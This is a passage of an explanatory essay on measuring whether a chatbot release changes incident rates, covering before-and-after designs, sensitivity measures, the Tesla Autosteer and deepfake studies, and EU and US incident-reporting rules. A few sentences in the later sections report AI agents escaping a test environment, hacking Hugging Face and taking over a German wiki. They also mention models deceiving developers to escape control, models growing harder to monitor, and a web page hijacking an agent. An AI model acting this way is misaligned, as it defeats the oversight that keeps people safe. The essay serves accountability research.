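The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the release. A lawsuit, a new image feature or the end of the school holidays in the same weeks would break that assumption. In the invented release described earlier, the burst of news coverage would raise the estimated jump if it came early and lower it if it came late. Young products also seldom grow at a constant rate, and a company may raise its usage limits on launch day. If the company rolls the model out over several weeks, the harm rate changes gradually,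 and part of the model effect ends up in c instead of τ.

Projecting a trend also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose about 50 reports arrive each week and the release changes nothing. With eight weeks of data on each side of the release, random variation alone would put the ratio of the average after it to the average before it between 0.87 and 1.15 in 95 per cent of cases. If the analyst instead compares the later weeks with a projection of the old trend, the range widens to between 0.69 and 1.45, because a small error in the estimated slope makes the projection less accurate with each week.

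### A product that had no release

If a rival chatbot kept its old model over the same weeks, its reports can stand in for what would have happened anyway. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

τ = log(after ÷ before, new model) − log(after ÷ before, comparison product)

Suppose reports about the chatbot with the new model rise from 100 to 150, while reports about its rival rise from 80 to 108. The ratios are 1.50 and 1.35, so the estimated effect is 1.50 ÷ 1.35 = 1.11, an 11 per cent rise rather than 50 per cent.

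This comparison works if both products' incident counts would have grown by the same percentage without the release, which is called the parallel trends assumption. The effect of general news coverage of chatbots then cancels out, but the effect of a lawsuit that names only one company does not. Analysts often adjust for recorded differences between the two trends. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* that the assumption can still fail if the adjustment omits another factor that changes over time.

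People who switch products cause a different problem. Suppose two equally harmful chatbots draw 100 reports a month each, and a tenth of the rival's users move to the new model. The counts become 110 and 90, and the design gives 110 ÷ 90 = 1.22. The new model appears to have raised harm by 22 per cent, although nobody's risk has changed, because the switching users' reports are added to one count and subtracted from the other.

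Suitable comparison products are also scarce. Large developers ship models almost every month, sometimes on the same day as a rival, so few chatbots go 16 weeks without a release of their own. An older model still on sale is one alternative, but the people who stay with it may differ more and more from those who leave.

### Harms that the model could not change

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that shares the same confounders. For a chatbot, it might be complaints about billing or stolen accounts. Uploads of known abuse images are another candidate, since matching software finds them whichever model is running. The analyst repeats the before-and-after comparison on the control:

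change in log reports of the harm = τ + γδ

change in log reports of the control = γ′δ

The second line contains no τ, so any change in the control is a sign of confounding. If the unrecorded factor affects both outcomes equally (γ′ = γ), subtracting the second line from the first leaves τ. Suppose complaints about dangerous advice rise by 60 per cent and billing complaints, the control, rise by 45 per cent. The corrected ratio is 1.60 ÷ 1.45, or about 1.10.

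It is hard to guarantee that a confounder affects both kinds of complaint equally. User growth should raise both, but a lawsuit over a suicide will prompt people to report harmful answers and not wrong invoices. A control that stays flat therefore rules out only the confounders that would have moved it. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues' count of negative posts about AI could reveal a general change of mood but not growth in the number of agents.

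A release can also raise the control count, because new subscribers who come for the model will complain about their bills too. A price change on launch day would also raise it. Subtracting the control removes harm among the new subscribers, so the estimate moves closer to the model effect and further from the total effect.

### Dates on which nothing was released

In a placebo test, the analyst runs the same comparison on dates when no model changed. If reports often rise by 30 per cent between one eight-week period and the next, a 30 per cent rise at a release is weak evidence about the model. The p-value comes from the ranking:

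p = (1 + number of placebo changes at least as large) ÷ (1 + number of placebo dates)

Two years of weekly counts contain only six separate 16-week windows for before-and-after comparisons. Comparisons at neighbouring dates share most of their weeks, so they are not independent. Even if the window containing the release shows the largest change of the six, the p-value is 1 in 6, or about 0.17.

The placebo test assumes that an ordinary week is as likely as a launch week to bring some unrelated disturbance. Companies break that assumption when they time launches for holidays or in response to rivals. Unannounced updates are also a problem, because a supposed placebo date may contain a real model change. A product with monthly releases may have no clean placebo windows. The test is still worth running, because Williams and colleagues found large week-to-week changes under a single model.

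### One release is one event

Data from the year before and the year after a launch may include 104 weekly counts and thousands of reports, but only one release. Any other change that began in the same week and persisted has the same before-and-after indicator, so more weeks of data will not separate its effect from that of the release.

Suppose events unrelated to the model typically push the number of reports in an eight-week period 15 per cent above or below its usual level. The difference between the periods before and after a release would then typically be off by about 21 per cent (15 × √2), even with a million reports a week. Averaging over ten releases would reduce this error to about 7 per cent if the errors were independent. If companies tend to launch at similar times, some of the error is common to all ten releases, and averaging does not remove it.

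Standard software will usually miss this, because it treats each week as a fresh observation. In practice, a busy week tends to follow a busy week. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.7, a year of counts carries about as much information about the average as nine independent weeks:

52 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ (1 + 0.7) ≈ 9

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and analysts usually treat values above about 2 as significant. With that correlation, a reported t-statistic of 3 should be about 1.3.

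### How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be?

None of the four designs removes every confounder, so a careful analyst will also calculate how strong a remaining confounder would have to be to account for the whole result. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, traces this approach to 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how closely an unknown trait would have to be linked to both smoking and lung cancer to explain the association between them.

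Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a version for linear regression in 2020. It describes an unrecorded factor by two shares, each between 0 and 1. R²_D is the share of the variation in the treatment that the factor explains. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains after the treatment has explained what it can. The factor reduces the estimate to zero if it biases the result in the right direction and

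R²_Y × R²_D ÷ (1 − R²_D) = f²

where f² is the square of the t-statistic divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of coefficients). The robustness value is the size of both shares when they are equal:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Take 52 weekly counts, a release at the midpoint and a t-statistic of 3, and assume for now that the weeks are independent. The regression has two coefficients, so f² = 9 ÷ 50 = 0.18, and the robustness value is:

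½ × (√(0.0324 + 0.72) − 0.18) ≈ 0.34

An omitted factor could erase the effect if it explained 34 per cent of the variation in the before-and-after indicator and 34 per cent of the remaining variation in reports. Many real factors explain far more than 34 per cent of the variation in the indicator, so they could erase the effect while explaining much less of the remaining variation in reports.

| Unrecorded factor | Share of the before-and-after indicator it explains | Share of the remaining variation in reports that would erase the effect |
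|---|---|---|
| News coverage in 8 of the 26 later weeks | 18% | 81% |
| News coverage in 13 of the 26 later weeks | 33% | 36% |
| A steady trend | 75% | 6% |
| A feature that ships a week after the model and stays | 93% | 1.4% |

Any steady trend, however slow, explains 75 per cent of the variation in the release indicator. To account for the whole estimated rise in reports, the trend then needs to explain only 6 per cent of the remaining variation in reports, because 0.06 × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 0.18. If weekly reports vary randomly by about 30 per cent, a t-statistic of 3 corresponds to a rise of about 28 per cent after the release. Growth of 1 per cent a week would produce that entire rise, and ChatGPT's audience grew at roughly that pace or faster in 2025 and 2026.

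The robustness value also depends on how the analyst groups the data. If a regression on a million separate conversations gave the same t-statistic of 3, f² would be 0.000009 and the robustness value about 0.003 instead of 0.34. Most of the variation between conversations occurs within weeks, and a factor that changes only from week to week cannot explain that variation. Strezhnev shows that the usual calculation therefore understates robustness when whole groups share a treatment, and corrects the calculation using the share of the outcome's variation that lies between groups. In a study of how sea-level rise affects opinions on climate policy, about a third of the remaining variation lay between counties, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 per cent.

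### The E-value

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, does a similar job for ratios. For a ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Reports rose 16 per cent after the invented release, so RR is 1.16 and the E-value is 1.16 + √(1.16 × 0.16) ≈ 1.6. An unrecorded factor could explain away the rise if it were 1.6 times as common after the release as before it and also multiplied reports by 1.6. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher.

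In that example, the news coverage passes easily, since it doubled reporting and was absent before the release.

The calculation assumes that the ratio is otherwise sound, with correct dates, correct exposure and no bias in which incidents are recorded. It accounts for chance only if the analyst repeats it for the confidence limit closer to 1. With 100 reports before the release and 116 after, the interval includes 1, so the E-value for that limit is 1, meaning that no confounding is needed to explain the rise.

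Neither the E-value nor the robustness value shows which confounders exist. Every 16 per cent rise has an E-value of 1.6, whether the remaining confounders are weak or strong. Smokers' risk of lung cancer was roughly nine times that of non-smokers, which gives an E-value of about 17. This was persuasive because researchers knew of no trait so closely tied to both smoking and cancer. An E-value of 1.6 is much less reassuring for a chatbot, because press coverage of it can double in a week.

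Choosing a measure also requires judgement from outside the data. Diegert and colleagues compare 11 measures of an omitted variable's strength, most of which rest on different assumptions that the data cannot test. Cinelli and Hazlett's parameters pass the two tests that Diegert and colleagues propose for a reasonable measure, while Emily Oster's more popular delta fails both. Diegert and colleagues also note that data alone cannot refute even the assumption that omitted variable bias is zero. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, write that the assumptions behind causal claims are untestable by nature and require strong knowledge of the subject. For a release, that means knowing what else the company shipped, what was in the news and how fast the audience was growing.

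### Tesla's 40 per cent

A dispute about Tesla's cars shows how much a before-and-after rate can depend on its denominator. After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, compared crashes that set off an airbag before and after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. NHTSA (2017) reported that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent".

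Owners could add the software to a car they already had, so IoT World Today (2017) called the data "a perfect before-and-after comparison". Comparing a car with itself removes many differences between drivers, but the rates covered all miles after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. When Tesla cited the figure after another fatal crash in 2018, the agency said its own comparison had been "cursory" and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", according to Insurance Journal (2018). The agency had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, which might have justified further investigation.

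Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, sued for NHTSA's data and received it 641 days after first requesting it. The firm's *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the agency's calculation. NHTSA had counted 86 crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, a fall of 39 per cent from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles.

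Tesla's data did not include the exact mileage at installation for most of the 43,781 cars. The table leaves out 135 cars with other gaps in their records.

| Mileage at installation | Cars | Crashes and miles before | Crashes and miles after | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million | 0.76 → 1.21 |
| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million | 1.59 → 0.71 |
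| Only a later reading | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million | No rate → 0.59 |
| No reading | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million | No rate → 0.77 |

In the last two rows, the agency counted 18 crashes before installation but no miles, which inflated the earlier crash rate. With only the 14,595 cars in the first two rows, the rate falls by 11 per cent instead of 39.

Even that figure is unreliable, because the agency ignored about 59 million miles that the cars in the second row drove between the two readings. That is 2.6 times as many miles as it counted before installation. The crash rate in that row rose by about 60 per cent if all of the ignored miles came before installation, and fell by about 77 per cent if they all came after.

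Among the 5,714 cars with complete data, crashes per mile rose by 59 per cent. According to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, Tesla objected that this result discarded the other 38,000 cars. That is a fair reason to doubt that Autosteer raised crash rates, but it does not supply the mileage data missing from the agency's figure.

The 59 per cent increase is also uncertain because it is based on only 32 and 64 crashes. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.04 to 2.43, so the true increase could be very small. The comparison also leaves out cars that were destroyed in crashes before they could receive Autosteer, so the earlier rate is probably too low. Quality Control Systems Corp. acknowledges this problem. Its regression also implied that driving further made a crash less likely, which may be a sign of inaccurate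 data.

Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, adjusted the mileage for the full set of cars and concluded that, if the analysis was correct, Autosteer made little or no difference. That is a reasonable guess, but no adjustment can recover mileage readings that Tesla did not supply.

Even complete mileage data would not have solved the problem of omitted variables. Tesla had added automatic emergency braking, collision warnings and blind-spot warnings as standard before it released Autosteer, so some of the earlier miles lacked features that all the later miles had. Tesla also kept improving the braking system after Autosteer's release. NHTSA cites research finding that automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes by 40 per cent.

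The designs described above could have helped. Quality Control Systems Corp. suggests comparing the cars with Teslas of the same models and years that never received Autopilot, which would have had many of the same updates. For a negative control, the agency could have used crashes in which another driver hit the Tesla without warning, since steering software could hardly have prevented those. In a 2018 insurance study, the Highway Loss Data Institute found 13 per cent fewer collision claims when Autopilot was enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

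An E-value would have been misleading, because it is valid only if the denominator is right, and the main error was in the denominator. A fall to 0.61 has an E-value of about 2.6, which seems to mean that only a strong confounder could explain it.

### A deepfake break in March 2022

In the Autosteer dispute, the analysts knew roughly when the product had changed and wanted to measure the effect. In a changepoint analysis, the analyst instead uses an algorithm to find when the counts changed, then looks for a cause.

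Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm to look for lasting shifts in the frequency of deepfake incidents, based on 296 incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. They had no count of how many deepfakes people made, so they estimated exposure from the popularity of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". They found a lasting upward shift in the adjusted series in March 2022, which they say coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion.

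Neither Roop nor FaceFusion had a public repository in March 2022. The software index Ecosyste.ms gives 28 May 2023 as the creation date of Roop's repository, more than 14 months after the break, and 17 August 2023 for FaceFusion's. The paper's appendix describes Roop as having triggered a viral explosion in 2023. The two tools may well have contributed to the surge in deepfakes that year, but they cannot have caused the March 2022 break.

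The adjustment makes the explanation doubtful even without the dates. Both tools are among the eight in the exposure estimate, and the algorithm searched for changes in what was left after removing the expected effect of exposure. If new tools had increased incidents in the way the model specifies, the adjustment would have removed that increase.

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers also spread a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The video was itself an incident, and it may have made journalists and database contributors look harder for others. It fits the date much better than the two tools do. But one video is a poor explanation for a shift that lasted 43 months, and an analyst who searches for events near a changepoint will usually find some. A changepoint placed at random in this period would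 have a 40 per cent chance of falling within a month of at least one of the 22 laws, platform policies and other governance events that the paper lists.

The date of the break is also uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues made the contribution of old tools to their exposure estimate decay faster, the main break moved to February 2022. In a check with the same settings as the main analysis, it fell in September 2021. When they let the algorithm divide the series more finely, it found breaks in October 2021 and January 2023 but none in March 2022. The database averaged only 0.7 deepfake incidents a month between October 2021 and December 2022, so a few incidents more or fewer could move the break by months.

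The paper calls its result robust because every setting separates an early period with few recorded incidents from a later one with more. This supports the claim that recorded incidents became more common, but it is little evidence of the cause. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, found that 52 of the 56 papers that one economics journal published in 2023 explicitly reported robustness checks. Such checks vary choices the researcher can see, such as the sample or the controls, and Prallon warns that they have limited power to measure bias from anything outside the data. If an event is missing from the deepfake data, every version of the analysis would leave it out.

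Abraham and colleagues also used before-and-after comparisons to test the governance events, with three months on each side. After TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, the adjusted series fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002), and they conclude that the policy worked. In the same test, the series rose by 1.77 standard deviations (p = 0.006) after Facebook began a contest to build better deepfake detectors. California's deepfake law and Facebook's own ban took effect within weeks of the contest's start, so the three months after it cover all three events.

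According to the paper's appendix, these comparisons are only descriptive. They also rest on very few cases, since at the average rate for those years, the six months around either event would contain one or two deepfake incidents. A simple placebo test would repeat the calculation for every month from 2017 to 2021 in which no law or policy changed. If swings of 1.8 standard deviations were common in those months, the changes around TikTok's policy and Facebook's contest could have happened without either having any effect.

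## What would companies and regulators have to record?

Companies already hold much of the information that outside analysts have to guess. A chatbot's developer can look up which model answered a message, when a safety filter changed and how many people used the product that week. A public incident entry usually contains none of this. Six records would let analysts adjust for most of the factors that distort before-and-after comparisons.

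| Record | Error it helps to remove |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and system prompt at the time of the event | Blaming a release for a silent update, a new prompt or a change in routing |
| Dated log of changes to features and filters | Crediting or blaming the model for a bundled change |
| Exposure by week, country, age band and topic | Mistaking growth, school holidays or a riskier traffic mix for a change in the model |
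| Date of the event as well as date of the report | Counting the old model's harms against the new one, or missing harms that surface late |
| How the case came to light | Mistaking press attention for harm |
| Dated log of changes to the detection method | Mistaking a more sensitive filter for a more dangerous model |

Companies and regulators would have to record the system prompt because changing it can change a chatbot's behaviour while the model stays the same. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a modified system prompt, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

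People who report an incident often don't know which model version they were using, but they may not need to. ChatGPT users can attach a conversation ID to a complaint, and OpenAI can use the ID to find the logs. A public database could collect the same IDs and ask the company to fill in the version later.

Exposure figures are most useful when the company breaks them down jointly, for example by age and topic together. If 10 per cent of conversations come from teenagers and 10 per cent concern mental health, teenagers' conversations about mental health could make up anything from none to 10 per cent of the total. Separate tables for age and topic would not show the actual share.

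Even all six records aren't enough to separate the effects of a filter and a model released on the same day. The company would have to release them a few weeks apart or give them to different random groups of users.

### How a case came to light

Nobody can record reporting propensity directly, because that would require a list of the incidents nobody noticed. The best substitute is to record how each case reached the company. In this invented example, exposure is constant and the company reviews the same number of randomly chosen conversations each month.

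| How the company first learned of the case | Month before release | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of conversations | 40 | 36 |
| User complaints | 45 | 54 |
| Journalists and lawyers | 15 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 165 |

The total rose by 65 per cent, almost entirely because journalists and lawyers reported more cases. Publicity can't affect the random review, which found slightly fewer cases. The 95 per cent interval for the change in the review runs from a fall of 43 per cent to a rise of 41 per cent. We can't conclude from the review that the new model is safer, but a 65 per cent rise in harm is hard to reconcile with it.

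When a company replaces a filter, it can run the old and new versions on the same week of traffic. If the old one flags 200 conversations and the new one flags 300, the company needs to divide later counts by 1.5 to compare them with earlier ones. An increase from 200 to 330 across the change would then be a rise of 10 per cent, not 65.

That correction assumes that the new model's failures are as easy to detect as the old one's, which may not be true. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, a release can lower the number of recorded incidents even if nobody has changed the filter. Human review of a random sample would offer some protection if the reviewers can recognise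 the failures.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act has two relevant reporting duties. One, *Article 73*, covers providers of high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it postponed the section that decides which systems are high-risk, so the duty has little to apply to yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* accordingly lists incident reporting among the delayed obligations.

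The European Commission has published a draft form for these reports. It has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*.

Article 55 already applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice, which companies may sign to show compliance, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment (TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Under the code's third draft, companies would report the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, as Ezell and colleagues note. The Commission issued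 a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury (CalMatters, 2025). The law's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, specifies four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that such state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

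| Rule | Who reports | What the report contains | Exposure | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Five sections in the draft form, including system data | No agreed measure | No duty to publish |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Chain of events and root causes, in the code's third draft | No agreed measure | No duty to publish |
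| SB 53 | Frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Date, reasons, description, internal use | Not among the four fields | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Date and brief summary | Not requested | No duty to publish |

The exposure column addresses the denominator problem, which Santoro said in April 2026 the EU's incident provisions had not solved. The Commission's questions in November don't solve it either. According to Uuk, they focused on how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, not on how much the models were used.

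California's yearly summary won't help much in judging a release. McGuireWoods (2025) describes it as anonymised and aggregated, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. If the summary shows 12 incidents, the public won't know which models were involved or whether the incidents came before or after a launch.

There may also be too few reports to analyse. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the definition clearly covers even the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and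 hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If a state received six reports a year, an eight-week period would contain about one.

The EU's reporting rules cover somewhat more incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable there, but that future ones may not be. Even when a company files a report, basic facts can remain unknown. According to TNW, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, but would not say when OpenAI sent it. A record of how the case was discovered would have shown that the company's own monitoring missed it.

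### Duties that begin with a release

The EU's postponement creates a new source of bias. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their designs change significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A major update can therefore bring a system under the reporting duty for the first time.

Suppose a recruitment tool causes four serious incidents a year, both before and after a redesign in 2028 that first brings it under the reporting duty. The official record will show none before the redesign and four a year after it. Reporting propensity has jumped on the same date that an analyst would use to judge the new version. Regulators could prevent this by requiring the company to hand over the previous year's incident records when the duty first applies.

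Article 55 poses a similar problem because, according to TNW, its duties start once a model is on the market. A launch can therefore make incidents appear in the record even if the model misbehaves at the same rate inside the company and in public. California's question about internal use helps because it lets an analyst set aside incidents from a company's own testing, which a public launch could not have caused.

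### Proposals for fuller records

Ezell and colleagues want much more detail about incidents involving AI agents. Each report would include the exact model and system version, the tools the agent used and their versions, and the settings needed to reproduce the event. Companies would also keep full activity logs with timestamps and locations, and a log of changes to the training and surrounding software for every new model version.

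These records would supply the version, the event date and much of the log of bundled changes, but not exposure, because the proposal is meant to explain why a particular incident happened. Investigators could learn that a malicious web page hijacked an agent without knowing whether such attacks succeed more often than under the old model.

Retention rules make exposure harder to reconstruct later. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Comparing the eight weeks before a release with the eight weeks after it requires 16 weeks of data. By the end of those 16 weeks, the company would still have many of the harmful conversations but would have deleted most of the ordinary ones from the old model's period.

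A company could account for changes in usage without keeping more private text. It could draw one in every 100,000 conversations at random, record the date, model version, country, age band and topic, and then delete the text. Suppose the sample contains 1,500 mental-health conversations from the eight weeks before a release and 2,400 from the eight weeks after. Conversations on that topic have risen by about 60 per cent, so a 60 per cent rise in mental-health incidents would not be evidence of a higher rate of harm per conversation.

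McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, is less ambitious about what outsiders will get. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but they mostly have not. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, where reporting is long established and faces less political opposition, and to label the data clearly as security incidents. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define the competing terms and seek a path to federal reporting.

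McGregor's plan is probably easier to carry out than a broad public duty, and it could make products safer. It would do little to help outsiders judge a release, since they couldn't see internal records and a security database would omit most harms to chatbot users.

European regulators could introduce recording requirements more easily, because the AI Act and the code of practice already require companies to monitor their systems after launch. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies a method of analysis. The Commission must publish a template for high-risk systems' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and the template could include weekly exposure and a log of detection changes.

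### Objections to disclosure

**Privacy.** Activity logs can contain names, medical details and other sensitive information, so Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting them in reports and giving investigators fuller versions when necessary. Exposure tables don't require transcripts, but counts for small groups can still reveal who is in them. A weekly table with 27 countries, five age bands and 20 topics has 2,700 cells, and the cell for teenagers in Malta who discuss self-harm might count very few people. The company could merge small countries or publish that cell monthly.

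Developers may want to keep their system prompts and the number of people using each product secret from rivals. Analysts mostly need to know when a prompt changed, so a version number and a date would be enough. They also don't need absolute user numbers. If a company sets exposure in the first week to 100 and publishes 117 for a later week, an analyst can correct for the growth exactly, because the true starting number cancels out of a before-and-after ratio. Rivals would still learn the growth rate, but delaying publication by a few months would make it less useful to them.

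Arnold and Llerena recommend that a company send a short notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a fuller report later. For less urgent events, they recommend periodic reports. Exposure tables also suit a periodic schedule, since an analyst needs them only after enough incidents have accumulated.

Legal exposure is the most serious objection to keeping detailed records. McGregor warns that a detailed internal account of a harm is just what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. If verdicts like this lead employees to write less down, the number of recorded incidents will fall for a reason unrelated to any model.

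According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about its regulator, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using the underlying facts. Publishing harm rates by category would reveal less about any one victim than publishing case files, although a high rate could still help prove that the company knew of a danger.

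Companies could also give auditors access to the complete records and publish only the results. The EU's AI Office has new powers that could support this. When a system is built on its developer's own general-purpose model, as ChatGPT is, the office can order the company to retain data needed to check compliance, and it can demand access and appoint outside auditors. An auditor could compare harm rates before and after a release within each topic and age band, then publish the ratio, its margin of error and a list of the factors adjusted for. Readers would have to trust the auditor's data, but they could see which factors were missing.
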